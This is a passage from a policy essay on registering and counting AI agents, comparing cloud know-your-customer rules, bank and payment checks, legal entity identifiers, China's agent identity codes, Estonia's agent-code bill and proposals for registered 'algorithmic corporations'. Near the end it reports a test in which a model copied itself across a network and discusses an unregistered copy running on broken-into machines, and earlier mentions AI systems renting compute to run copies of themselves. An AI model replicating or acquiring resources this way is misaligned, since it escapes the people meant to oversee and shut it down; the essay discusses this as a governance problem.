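Deployers can more easily see what their agents are, and some designs would give each firm its own register. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform with a live directory of a company's agents and what each can do. Software without a valid signature can't start, and every outside request must pass through a single gateway. An agent missing from the directory would therefore struggle to do anything outside the platform, which should keep the directory nearly complete. But it would not include an agent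 that an employee runs on a laptop. Deployers also have the strongest reason to leave agents out, because they are the ones who face the limits, fees and liability.

The US government is a large deployer that doesn't yet have such a register. In August 2026, Doug Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, called for "a common identity system" that would cover AI agents as well as people and devices. He said the government had no unified way to establish agents' identities across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). His office planned to start testing tools in the fall. Cossa was concerned about access, because agents now request and change data as users do, and the government needs to know which agent is asking before it decides what to allow. The same system could also count agents, but only those that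 work for the government, and the government might never publish the count.

### Cloud companies and know-your-customer rules

Banks have a duty to check who their customers are, known as "know your customer" (KYC). *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the United States extend this duty to companies that rent out computing power, in order to find out who was training the most capable models. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out how much computation a customer has used without looking at its code or data. A customer approaching a threshold, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4, would have to identify its owners and directors and explain what the computing was for. The cloud company would report high-risk customers to the government.

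The cloud company would have trouble checking the explanation. Training a model and running one both take a lot of computing power, and some providers sell "confidential" computing that hides a customer's data even from the provider. Egan and Heim suggest looking at the type of cluster, how its chips are connected and how long the customer uses it. These clues might show that a customer is running a model, but not how many agents it serves. Egan and Heim's proposal doesn't cover the computing used to run models.

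Even a threshold for running models would miss the travel company. Its 40 servers need no AI chips because they spend most of their time waiting for replies from a model that runs on the developer's chips. Those chips would count towards the threshold, but under the developer's name.

Customers can also split their work to stay below a threshold. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, people began dividing large sums into smaller ones, and Egan and Heim expected AI developers to try something similar. Splitting is easier with agents than with training, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, while 1,000 agents can run on ten clouds and never communicate. Cloud companies could catch some splitting by comparing customer lists, though US competition law may restrict that.

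KYC could still help with agents that nobody would register. Egan and Heim mention that an AI system might try to rent computers to run copies of itself. A cloud company that made sure every customer was a real person or company would make this harder, even if it knew nothing about the software its customers ran.

The United States has only partly adopted the idea. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed making US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, as a 2021 executive order had directed. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed in March 2025 in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), a House bill drafted in January 2026, would require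 similar checks to detect certain foreign organisations training AI models, which suggests that no general duty was in force by then. In the same month, an export rule in the Federal Register (2026) made KYC a condition of some licences to ship advanced chips to China, requiring the recipient to screen out unauthorised parties who might use the chips remotely.

A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, and linked data centres count as one. US guidance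 from 2009 and 2014 had treated cloud computing as outside export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip restrictions.

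Data centres therefore have a new reason to find out who owns their customers, but the rule doesn't require them to find out what the customers run. It treats a Chinese company's 100,000 agents and its weather simulations alike, and it doesn't apply to an American company's agents.

### Banks, payment networks and websites

Of the candidates, banks are the easiest for a law to reach, since US banks already have to identify the people behind business accounts. In November 2026, the Treasury's financial crime agency, FinCEN, proposed changing how often banks must collect this information, among other revisions, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). But a bank may not know that a customer is using an agent, because an agent that logs in with the customer's password looks the same to the bank as the customer. GLEIF points out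 that banks' terms may forbid customers from sharing login details with third parties, which gives customers a reason not to mention the agent.

Visa's and Mastercard's schemes for agents have been processing purchases since December 2025, according to GLEIF. Each network could list the agents that use its scheme, but not those that pay by bank transfer or buy nothing. An agent that used both schemes would be on both lists.

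A payment network's list is also of little use outside the network. Concordium's *Visa, Mastercard and Experian Built Agent Trust at the Payment Layer* argues that identity inside the payment system is "most useful today and least portable tomorrow". Concordium has an interest in saying this because it sells a rival system based on a public ledger, but a clinic or library would learn little from an agent's standing with Visa.

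Websites would be worse at counting agents. An agent that compares prices on 40 sites in a morning would appear on 40 lists, and nobody could remove the duplicates if its identifier differed from site to site. Websites are more useful as checkpoints. They can refuse unregistered agents, and an auditor can compare the sites' visit records with the registry.

### Legal entity identifiers

The legal entity identifier (LEI) system, which GLEIF oversees, is the nearest thing to a working worldwide registrar for the organisations behind agents. An LEI is a code for one company or other organisation. The G20 asked for better identification in derivatives markets after the global financial crisis. Trade Treasury Payments attributes the LEI's success in those markets to its place in regulation. GLEIF's chief executive, Kech (2026), writes in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* that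 more than 3.4 million organisations now have an LEI.

GLEIF proposes extending the system to agents with a "mandate credential". Suppose a chief financial officer wants an agent to exchange currencies for the company:

1. The company's digital LEI proves which organisation it is, and a second credential proves that the officer holds that position.
2. The officer issues the agent a mandate that states what it may do, with whom, up to what amount and until when.
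3. The agent sends all three credentials to the payment provider with its instruction.
4. The provider checks each credential, makes sure that nobody has revoked the mandate, and pays only if the transaction is within its limits.

This would be very good evidence of who is responsible for a payment, but it wouldn't show how many agents the company has. GLEIF doubts that a fixed identity suits software whose models, tools and sub-agents keep changing, and prefers to track who controls an agent and what it may do. Kech calls this "much more efficient" than giving each agent its own identity. The company issues the mandates, so a count of them would depend on its own records. GLEIF leaves open whether an agent may pass part of its mandate to a sub-agent or each sub-agent needs its own. If agents can pass mandates on, a single credential from the officer could cover any number of instances.

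Legal entity identifiers (LEIs) would work well in the principal field of a registry entry. *AGTP-LEI* (Hood, 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes tying agents' identifiers to them. A company has the same LEI at every bank and model host, so a registrar could combine its spending allowances without matching names. The LEI system also records which companies own which, so it could help expose a firm that spread its agents across subsidiaries. It doesn't cover private individuals, who would need some other reference.

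Someone still has to check each payment against current limits and sanctions. GLEIF considers five candidates for this job: the bank, the payment network, an identity provider, a startup and the company itself. It warns that each has commercial reasons to want the job. The same warning applies to GLEIF, which names itself as a possible identity provider.

### State registrars, federations and public ledgers

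A state registrar would not observe running agents directly, but it could order others to report them. It could register agents itself or leave that to intermediaries such as China's registration service providers. A single national list would avoid double counting within the country, though it would miss agents run from abroad and might omit the government's own.

A registrar would also have a lot of power if agents needed its approval to work. Pautsch and colleagues recall that the removal of one trivial package from npm, an online registry of software packages, disrupted thousands of projects. If banks and websites turned away unregistered agents, a mistaken deletion could stop a hospital's or an airline's agents within minutes. The registrar should therefore have to give notice before removing an entry, except in an emergency, and there should be a quick way to appeal.

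A federation spreads this power. Drake borrows the structure of the domain name system. A governance authority sets the rules, one operator keeps the central register, and competing registrars enrol agents. The authority can replace a failed operator using a backup copy held by someone else. If a registrar loses its accreditation, its agents can move to another and keep their identifiers. Competition among registrars makes it easier to leave a bad one, but also to find a lax one. The operator never deletes a record, so the register would only grow, even if the number of running agents fell.

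Some designs use a public ledger, a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single registrar can quietly change it. Huang and colleagues describe a platform in which a company can copy every agent's registration to a ledger called Polygon. Each entry holds the agent's risk tier and digital fingerprints of its credentials and compliance record. Any change to an agent's risk or permissions needs approval from an organisation that runs through the ledger. Companies running small pilots can opt out.

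A ledger would be a poor place for live entries, mainly because it protects entries from later changes without checking that they are true. If a company registered 10,000 agents that didn't exist, the ledger would preserve the false entries. Nobody could delete personal details entered by mistake, and competitors could watch a company's agents start and stop. At two million starts an hour, the ledger would have to accept about 1,100 starts and ends every second, far too many for any group to approve one by one. A better use would be to publish a fingerprint of the registry's totals in one ledger entry a day, which would prevent the registrar from secretly revising old figures.

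### Dividing the work

None of the candidates does well on all four tests, so it makes sense to split the job. Model hosts would keep the live entries, an independent auditor would check samples of them, and the regulator would receive only totals. The large hosts are few enough for a regulator to supervise, and the government would not hold a list of everyone's agents.

Deployers would still have to attach an instance identifier to each request. The host would open an entry when a new identifier appeared and close it when the deployer reported that the instance had ended or when the entry lapsed. Every minute, the host would send the regulator the number of live instances of each model version.

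The auditor would need to sample both entries and requests. Checking random entries for recent traffic would reveal dead entries, and checking random requests for matching entries would reveal instances the host had left out. If 1% of instances had no entry, a random sample of 300 instances would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If 50 instances in a sample of 1,000 had no entry, the auditor could estimate that the host had left out about 5% of its instances, give or take 1.4 percentage points. These figures are nearly the same whether the host has a hundred thousand instances or a hundred million.

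A host could defeat this check by hiding a whole data centre from the auditor, who can sample only the traffic the host discloses. The cloud company, despite its limited view, could help detect this because it knows how many chips the host rents. If a host rents 10,000 chips but discloses only enough traffic to occupy 6,000, the auditor can ask what the other 4,000 are doing. For a host with its own data centres, the auditor could use chip purchases and electricity bills instead.

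If a deployer gave many instances one identifier, the auditor might notice unrelated conversations running under it at the same time. It would be harder to notice that a deployer had given a reopened session a new identifier.

The arrangement would miss self-hosted agents and agents on foreign hosts beyond the regulator's reach. It would also fail to show when one principal runs many agents. If a company ran 5,000 agents at each of four hosts, the regulator would see four slightly larger totals, but not that one company controlled 20,000 agents.

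Hosts could send an auditor an identifier for each large principal, such as a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), with the number of agents it runs, and the auditor could add up each principal's agents across hosts. Competing hosts wouldn't have to show each other their customer lists. But if hosts reported only principals with at least 1,000 agents, someone could run 999 at each of 20 hosts, or 19,980 in all, without appearing in any report. A lower threshold would catch more of these cases but give the auditor more private information to protect.

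Experience with banks suggests that companies and their customers would pay most of the cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. The 2024 federal budget gave FinCEN $229 million, less than 1% of that. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to be a light burden because very few customers train frontier models. That argument doesn't apply to an agent registry, which would involve every customer of every host.

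The cost of a registry depends on whether it has to identify people. Hosts already record usage for billing, so a simple count by model version would add fairly little cost. Enforcing limits on principals would require identity checks, which are likely to be the expensive part.

The regulator should choose the auditor and pay it from a levy on hosts, because an auditor that depends on a host for its fee has a reason to overlook problems. Charging the levy per registered agent would reward hosts for leaving agents out, so revenue or the number of chips would be a better basis. Small hosts would find the fixed costs hardest to bear. Exempting them would be fair, but people could then easily avoid the registry by using a small host.

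## Agent registration in China and Estonia

China and Estonia both plan to give AI agents official identity codes and keep a register of them. China has published national guidance, and Estonia's cabinet approved a bill in November 2026. Both governments mainly want to know which agent is acting and who is behind it. To be useful for counting, their registers would also have to show officials how many copies of a given model are running today, which is harder.

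### China's policy opinions of May 2026

On May 8, 2026, China's Cyberspace Administration, its main economic planning agency and its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued joint opinions on the use and development of agents. The opinions set a direction for later rules and standards. Under them, officials are to "explore" creating agent registration platforms, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. These platforms would manage agents' digital identities, let users search for agents and publish what each agent can do. They would also hold information about developers, deployment methods, interface protocols and compliance certificates.

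This would make a good directory, where a company that needed an agent to fill in customs forms could find one and check who made it. But the list doesn't include when an agent started, when it ended, when it was last known to be running, or which underlying model it uses. The same passage calls for indicators to monitor the future network of agents, but the opinions don't name any. The number of running agents could become one.

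Registration might not cover every agent. In sensitive sectors, regulators would decide where agents may work and could require companies to file information about them, test them and recall faulty ones. For office work and entertainment, the opinions rely more on self-assessment, reporting and the rules of the platforms that distribute agents. A register based on the filings would therefore leave out many office assistants. It would also need to record model versions to help much in a recall.

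Geopolitechs adds that many Chinese experts expect compute quotas, credit ceilings, access permissions and shutdown mechanisms to keep agents under control. Such limits don't depend on a count of agents if they apply to the principal, which may be partly why the opinions don't require one.

### From verification to revocation

The technical part of China's scheme is GB/Z 185-2026, a series of seven documents on connecting agents to each other. The national standards administration presented it at a press conference on June 26. The prefix "GB/Z" marks national guidance, which companies don't have to follow. More than 70 companies helped write the series, according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's explainer, *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026).

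The main aim is to get agents from different vendors to work together. The state broadcaster CCTV emphasised lower development costs and faster product launches (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). The seven parts cover the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, agent descriptions, discovery, interaction and tool use.

Codes come from organisations called registration service providers. The ministry describes the process in this order:

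1. The provider verifies the agent.
2. It creates an account for the agent.
3. It allocates an identity code.
4. It issues credentials.
5. Later, it can update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration.

Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact. If the supplier in the cloud-computing example used its own agent to answer price requests, that agent and the price collector would first check each other's credentials. This gives companies a reason to register their agents, since an unregistered agent could not interact with those in the scheme. The incentive is weaker for agents that only edit their users' files or browse ordinary websites.

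Like the legal status in Blycha and colleagues' design, the last step covers only an agent's authority, not whether it is running. A company could keep running an agent after the provider suspended the agent's code, though other agents in the scheme should then refuse to deal with it. The ministry's explanation does not mention regular renewal, which would let the registry drop agents that have crashed.

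Authentication records could provide some of the missing information. A provider that logged each check could report how many codes were used on a given day and how many seemed dormant. But if a thousand copies shared one code, the log would show them as one busy agent.

The standards administration plans to make the part of the series on identity codes, now voluntary, a mandatory national standard, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*. Officials have given no date, and they first want to recruit organisations to test the codes and collect their feedback. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, warns European companies that every agent operating in China may soon need a code. Testing of the wider protocol began earlier. 马's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, an article from China's Science and Technology Daily, reports that 27 organisations,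 including Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom, joined the first pilots in December 2025.

### A product or a running copy?

Each code belongs to "one single agent", according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, but it is unclear what counts as one agent. A vendor with thousands of copies of the same travel assistant might count them as one agent, while someone counting instances would count thousands. A catalogue entry for the identity-code part, *GB/Z 185.2-2026* (2026), refers to "autonomous software entities", which is ambiguous in the same way.

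The best clue to the national standard is a January 2026 internet draft from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, *Agent Collaboration Protocols Architecture for Internet of Agents* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It describes a similar system that divides the work of connecting agents among five "domains", four of which have the same names as in the national series. The draft appears to be related to the national standard but is not its text.

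In the draft, an agent's identity code may contain identifiers for the registration centre and the company that provides the agent, a serial number for the "agent entity and instance", and a check code. If "entity" means the product and "instance" means the running copy, the code could identify both, much like the two-part identifier that Chan and colleagues proposed. An official could then group the codes by product and count the copies of each.

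The wording is open to other readings. "May" makes these fields optional. The draft doesn't define "instance", which could mean one customer's installation, and that might last for years and handle thousands of conversations at once. The draft also lets each code manager decide what makes a code unique within its own area. One registration centre could therefore give a code to each product and another to each installation, in which case adding their totals would make no sense.

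The rest of the registration process seems to suit products or lasting installations better than short-lived copies. After an agent gets its code and credentials, it submits a description of its abilities, which the system reviews and publishes so that other agents can find it. This makes sense for a translation service that will be available all year, but much less for a price collector that will finish in ten minutes, especially if five identical ones are running beside it.

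For the cloud-computing job, a company following this process would probably register three agents, with one code each, to cover all 25 instances: the one that examines services, the price collector and the checker. If each running copy needed its own code, the registration provider would have to verify 25 agents, most of them identical. Automatic verification could handle that number, but it would have to be much simpler than a review of a new product.

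The number of codes issued so far might help to settle the question, but there is no reliable figure. *China Releases First National Standards for AI Agent Interoperability and Identity*, published on the anonymous website 0dev, puts it at more than 2,000. Neither the ministry's explanation nor SESEC's account of the press conference gives a number. If 2,000 is right and all the codes went to the 27 pilot organisations, they would average about 74 each. A company the size of Huawei could easily have 74 kinds of agent, but 74 running copies would be very few. This is weak evidence, because a pilot might cover only a small selection of a company's agents.

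It is not yet settled whether a Chinese code identifies an agent product or a running copy of one. It seems more likely to identify a product or a lasting installation, and it may have an optional field for a more specific number.

### Codes for humanoid robots

China has a much clearer rule for humanoid robots, where one body is one unit. In 2026, a development zone in Beijing launched a platform that follows each robot from manufacture to recycling. Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) gives the structure of the 29-character code:

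| Characters | What they identify |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country |
| 3–6 | Manufacturer |
| 7–12 | Product model |
| 13–29 | Individual robot |

The platform has issued identifiers for more than 28,000 robots of over 200 models, according to Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026). That is an average of about 140 robots per model. The distinction between an individual and its model remains unclear for software agents. An official could count the robots of one model by selecting the codes with the same manufacturer and model characters and counting the serial numbers. Leaving out robots that their owners had reported as scrapped would give the number still in existence.

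The count would depend on manufacturers taking part and owners reporting scrapped robots, and it would not show how many robots were switched on. The code is currently based on a voluntary group standard issued by an industry body, but officials are preparing mandatory standards. More than 30 leading robot companies and several cities have signed up.

A complete register of robots could give a poor count of the AI agents that control them. Robots, like aircraft, are hard to copy and so easier to count than software, but an update could put a new AI model into thousands of them overnight without changing a single code. One AI system in a data centre could also control a hundred robots, each with its own code.

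### Estonia's agent code

Estonia already gives residents personal identification codes, which public databases use to refer to the same person. In June 2026 the government announced that it would extend digital identity to AI agents. According to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, agents could act for people, companies or organisations within set limits, and others could check what they had done. Prime Minister Kristen Michal said it must be clear who is acting for whom, with what rights, and who is ultimately responsible.

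Some of the press took this to mean that Estonia would give legal rights to software, and a former minister wrote of the first official non-human member of society. In *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026) calls the plan "modest" and says it only extends Estonia's existing arrangements for acting on someone else's behalf. Ilves presents this as a personal view, not government policy.

The draft law that followed was narrower than the announcement. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises a report by the public broadcaster ERR, explains that an "agent code" would be linked to a person and stored in a shared register. Authorities could look up the code to see whom an agent was acting for. The original plan let both companies and individuals register agents, and let each person have several. Under the revised plan, only individuals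 can register agents at first, one each, and the government will see how that works before going further.

This limit keeps the register simple, but it means a code does almost nothing to identify a particular running agent. Suppose an Estonian uses one agent to sort email, another to compare phone plans and a third to book flights. She can register only one of them, so the other two must either work without a code or use the registered agent's. If the flight agent has the code and starts five copies to search different airlines, the copies might all use it too. The public accounts of the draft don't make clear whether that would be allowed, or whether she would have to tell the register when she switched to another company's model.

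In reply to critics, the economy and industry minister, Liina Vahtras, said the codes would not give agents identities of their own and would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. Her reply suggests a simpler reading, in which the agent code is a second code for the person, used to distinguish what software did for them from what they did themselves. One code would then be enough for any number of agents, and it would not need to change when the software did.

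### The objections from Cybernetica and others

The consultation on the draft lasted 12 days. *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), in the business newspaper Деловые ведомости, reports that by October 19 practitioners, public bodies and lawyers had criticised the draft, while other ministries had stayed silent. The longest criticism reported, at 11 pages, came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. Cybernetica called the draft incomplete, contradictory and poorly prepared, warned that it could be dangerous in its current form, and advised ministries not to approve it.

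Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, told ERR that registering an agent does not by itself make it secure. He said the agent also needs a strong way to prove its identity and sign documents, comparable to the ID card, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID that Estonians use. If agents had weaker protection and their users gave them broad powers, overall security could fall.

For example, someone might protect a bank account with Smart-ID and then let an agent make payments using only a password. A thief could then make payments by stealing the agent's password, without having to defeat Smart-ID. The payment would arrive with a valid agent code, and the register would point to the account's owner, who had no part in the theft.

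This is a strong objection, and the minister's reply doesn't answer it. The minister says agents will have no identity of their own, which addresses the fear that software might become a legal person. The reply doesn't explain how a bank or tax office would know that a request with a particular code came from the agent registered under that code. Estonia's data protection regulator has also questioned what an entry in the register could prove, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system*.

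Estonia is studying this problem in a separate project. *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, a page from the state's information system authority (RIA), describes research on how a public service can verify an agent's authority, allow only suitable actions and keep responsibility clear. The agent code covers how a person gives an agent that authority. It would be safer to have both ready before people rely on the code for anything important.

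The State Chancellery was the only government body to approve the draft by the deadline. No ministry had approved it, though this did not amount to rejection, and the cabinet still approved a bill on November 12. The bill would amend the Public Information Act, according to *Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026). *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (Деловые ведомости, 2026) reports that supporters see the plan as a bold step and critics see it as a publicity stunt. The stated purpose is to make clear whether a person or an agent performed an action, and to keep agents' actions safe, controlled and linked to a particular person. Parliament has the final say on the bill. It is unclear how far the approved version addresses Cybernetica's objections.

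### Reading a count from the registers

Neither agent register would pass the test as its government has described it.

| | Chinese agent code | Chinese robot code | Estonian agent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one code stands for | Probably a product or lasting installation | One robot body | One person's registered agent |
| Can an official group the codes by AI model? | Not from the information listed so far | No, only by robot model | Not under the plan as described |
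| Does the register show what is running? | No, only whether a code is valid | No, only whether a robot has been retired | Not under the plan as described |
| Legal status | Guidance, with a mandatory standard planned | Voluntary, with mandatory standards in preparation | Bill approved by the cabinet |

In Estonia, officials could learn from the total how many people had registered an agent, but very little about the software. If 300,000 of the country's roughly 1.4 million residents registered one, they might have 20,000 agents running on a given afternoon, or two million. Officials also couldn't tell how many agents would be affected if one popular model developed a fault.

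Because the Estonian code refers to the person, a bank could still use it to apply one shared limit to all of that person's agents without matching up separate codes. The limit would apply only at that bank and only to agents that used the code.

China's scheme is closer to being able to count agents, because it already has registration providers, credentials and perhaps a place in the code for an instance number. It would still need a clear definition of "instance" that every provider follows, and fields for the model version and when the agent was last known to be running. Registration providers could not examine every new copy in detail, but they could verify a product once and let the company that runs it number and report the copies, as with registration in blocks.

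All this would add work for companies that joined the scheme mainly to make their agents compatible with other people's. China may decide that it only needs to know the product and the company behind it, which could be enough for many investigations. But if officials do want a count, it would be easiest to decide what one code stands for during the pilots, because changing that once the codes are mandatory could mean replacing every code already in use.

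## Making deployers register their agents

Registration mostly benefits banks, investigators and regulators rather than the deployer. A travel company that registers 1,000 booking agents has to issue identifiers, report when agents start and stop, and accept blame that it might otherwise have escaped. China plans to make its identity codes mandatory, but there are less strict ways to get deployers to register.

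| Means, from lightest to heaviest | Who applies it | What happens if an agent isn't registered |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary use | Nobody | Nothing |
| Better access for registered agents | Websites, banks and other services | The agent gets slower or more limited service |
| Refusal of service | The same services | The agent can't use the service |
| Duty on deployers | Government | The deployer faces a penalty |
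| Duty on those who deal with agents | Government | A business that served the agent faces a penalty |

### Voluntary listing

Some private projects rely on voluntary registration. In *A critical and timely question*, Dyson supports a proposed .agent registry where owners could list their public-facing agents, and discloses being an adviser to the foundation behind it. The design published by AI Frontiers also needs no new law. A business could ignore an agent's identity, check only that it has an identifier, or look up parts of its profile, depending on the stakes.

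ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and similar public ledgers, offers some evidence of how voluntary registries turn out. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) summarises two studies of it. Xiong and colleagues found that many entries were placeholders rather than active agents. Mafrur and Khusumanegara found many registrations but little sign of activity outside a small group of agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that placeholders are easy to create because people can make an entry first and add the agent's description later. The registry numbers its entries in order, so the latest number is a count of all entries created, including the empty ones.

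A voluntary registry can list thousands of agents that don't exist and omit thousands whose deployers saw no reason to join. The two errors might cancel out, but nobody could tell from the total whether they had.

### Better access and refusal of service

Chan and colleagues suggest that services could give deployers a reason to register their agents. An agent that books a hotel by clicking through web pages may be slow and make mistakes. A plugin that connects the agent directly to the booking software could be more reliable, and the hotel could reserve it for agents with IDs. But someone else might write a plugin that doesn't require an ID, so the hotel may also have to restrict agents without IDs on the service itself.

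A limit on requests is a mild restriction. A cap of 30 a minute wouldn't bother a person, but it would slow down an agent that would otherwise send 3,000. Like a spending limit, the cap would have to apply to the principal, not to each copy of the agent.

The hotel also has to know which visitors are agents. Chan and colleagues propose using CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to tell people from software, and visitors that failed would have to show an ID or accept restricted service. They see this as a stopgap because software is getting better at passing the tests.

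They find a hopeful precedent in HTTPS, the encrypted connection that most websites now use. It became normal without central enforcement because browser makers, search engines and other organisations promoted it. Browsers also warn people about sites that lack it, which puts those sites at a disadvantage. Personal AI assistants could one day warn their users about agents without IDs. But browser warnings reached nearly everyone because a few companies make the browsers that most people use. Agents don't yet go through anything similar to reach a service.

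For now, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments in high-stakes settings. For example, a payment service might slow down agents without IDs but still serve them. The researchers accept that governments could require IDs for large transactions, but they oppose a universal requirement because IDs bring costs and privacy risks, and because it isn't clear what information would justify turning an agent away.

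Keeping services open to both groups would also let a payment company compare fraud among agents with and without IDs. The comparison would need care, since honest deployers are probably more likely to register. Chan and colleagues also note that a registered agent could buy something for an unregistered one, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a teenager.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues want the law to go much further, with AI agents acting through an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. Like an ordinary company, an A-corp could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public registry would record each A-corp, its owners, the public keys of the agents that may act for it, and what each key permits.

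A purchase by a warehouse's A-corp might work like this:

1. The human owner registers the A-corp and gives its digital certificate to an AI manager.
2. The manager authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $10,000 on stock until the end of March.
3. The registry publishes the purchasing agent's public key with those limits.
4. The agent signs an order, and the supplier's software checks the signature and the limits against the registry.
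5. If the order is for $12,000, or arrives in April, the check fails and the supplier doesn't fill it.

Arbel and colleagues expect that checking an AI agent's authority will take a fraction of a second. With a human representative, a supplier may have to contact the company and ask for board resolutions, and may still not learn of a private limit on that person's authority.

The A-corp also gives a court something to seize. Agents need money and computing power to do anything, so the AIs running an A-corp would have a reason to avoid fines and to be careful with its keys. If one copy of Claude controls an A-corp and wants to book a flight to Istanbul, it might let another copy that prefers Copenhagen look up taxi prices, but it wouldn't hand over the whole budget. Arbel and colleagues predict that A-corps with careless managers will run out of money, and that the survivors will behave like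 single agents with consistent goals. This is their answer to the problem of "thick" identity.

This is also why the registry proposed in *How to Count AIs* would count legal entities rather than instances. The arrangement is supposed to work without any human knowing "how many AI entities, of what kind, comprise the A-corp". If the 25 instances cutting a cloud-computing bill belonged to one A-corp, the registry would list one company for all of them. It might list several keys, but two copies could share a key, and an agent that did only internal work might not need one.

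That is enough for some purposes. An investigator could trace a signed purchase to the owners, and a court could hold the A-corp accountable without knowing which copy made the decision. The A-corp's assets would also roughly limit its agents' total spending, although an owner could set up several A-corps and fund each one. The registry would help little after a fault in a popular model, because the facts Arbel and colleagues list for each entry don't include the model version.

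Rajagopalan objects to relying on legal personhood at all. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reports Rajagopalan's argument that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers could become legal persons because human officeholders acted for them, and the law could find, question, prosecute and replace those people. An A-corp only partly meets this objection. The police can find its human owner, but the owner may know nothing about the decision they ask about.

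### Why Arbel and colleagues want a mandate

Arbel and colleagues expect some businesses to insist on dealing with registered A-corps, particularly when large sums are involved. They give four reasons why this demand won't be enough.

- **Strangers:** A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check its registration.
- **Deception:** An agent may present false credentials, and without penalties it risks little by trying.
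- **Complicity:** A money launderer or a buyer of illegal goods may prefer a deal in which nobody checks identities.
- **Willful blindness:** Even an honest business may avoid checking, because checks cost money and what it doesn't know can't be held against it.

The fourth reason seems the most important for ordinary commerce, since it applies to businesses that would register if the law required it. A mandate would do less about complicity, because two criminals who want to stay anonymous will ignore a duty to register. Prosecutors may still find it easier to prove that an agent was unregistered than to prove what it was used for.

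Arbel and colleagues propose that agents taking economically significant actions should have to act through a registered A-corp and show its credentials. Businesses and platforms would have to check those credentials, as banks check their customers' identities. A business that failed to check could share liability for harm the agent caused, and anyone who presented false credentials could face criminal charges.

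Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, also favours a duty to check that an agent is registered before doing business with it. Employers already have to verify that new staff are allowed to work, which spreads enforcement across thousands of workplaces. A similar rule for agents would cover foreign ones too, since they would need registration to do business. It would also create a kind of off switch, because an agent that lost its registration would lose its customers. Hadfield doubts that private registries could do the same, because they can bind only their own members and not third parties.

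Revoking an agent's registry entry would cut the agent off from law-abiding businesses, but the software would keep running. If one entry covered a company's 5,000 agents, revoking it over one agent's conduct would also cut off the other 4,999.

A more basic difficulty with the duty to check is that a shop has to know it is dealing with an agent. Arbel and colleagues say that people who buy things for themselves would face no new checks. But a shop would find it as hard as a bank does to spot an agent logged in as its owner. It would have to let some agents through unchecked or start asking people to prove they are human.

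Arbel and colleagues also offer a lighter version, limited to areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, which are close to the settings Chan and colleagues would choose. The main remaining disagreement is how to treat an agent without an ID. Chan and colleagues would let it in on worse terms until there is more evidence, while Arbel and colleagues would penalise the business that dealt with it.

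Blycha and colleagues add an argument for acting early. If an agent registers late, there may be no record of who authorised its earlier actions. Each month without a requirement also adds unregistered agents that a later law would have to cover. These drawbacks of waiting have to be weighed against the risk of writing the wrong design into law. In the Chinese pilots, even what one code stands for is still unsettled.

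A duty on deployers to register their agents can't cover an agent that has no deployer. Blycha and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic in which an openly available model copied itself to every machine in an eight-machine network in four of five trials, though the testers had simplified the task and made the machines trivial to break into. If a copy spread this way outside a laboratory, nobody would be there to register it. If businesses refused to deal with unregistered agents, the copy would have trouble buying computing power or selling its work, but it could still use the machines it had broken into.

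Other scholars would put less weight on new legal duties. Desai and Riedl, whose work appears in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argue that the technical infrastructure connecting agents and their developers already constrains the agents, arguably more than the law constrains human agents. They want developers to build agents that explain their plans before acting. That could prevent some mistakes, but regulators still wouldn't know who was running which agents.

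### Werbach's three tiers

Werbach (2026) proposes in *Agents, Inc* to reward registration instead of requiring it. The idea comes from company law, where owners who register a business usually don't have to pay its debts themselves.

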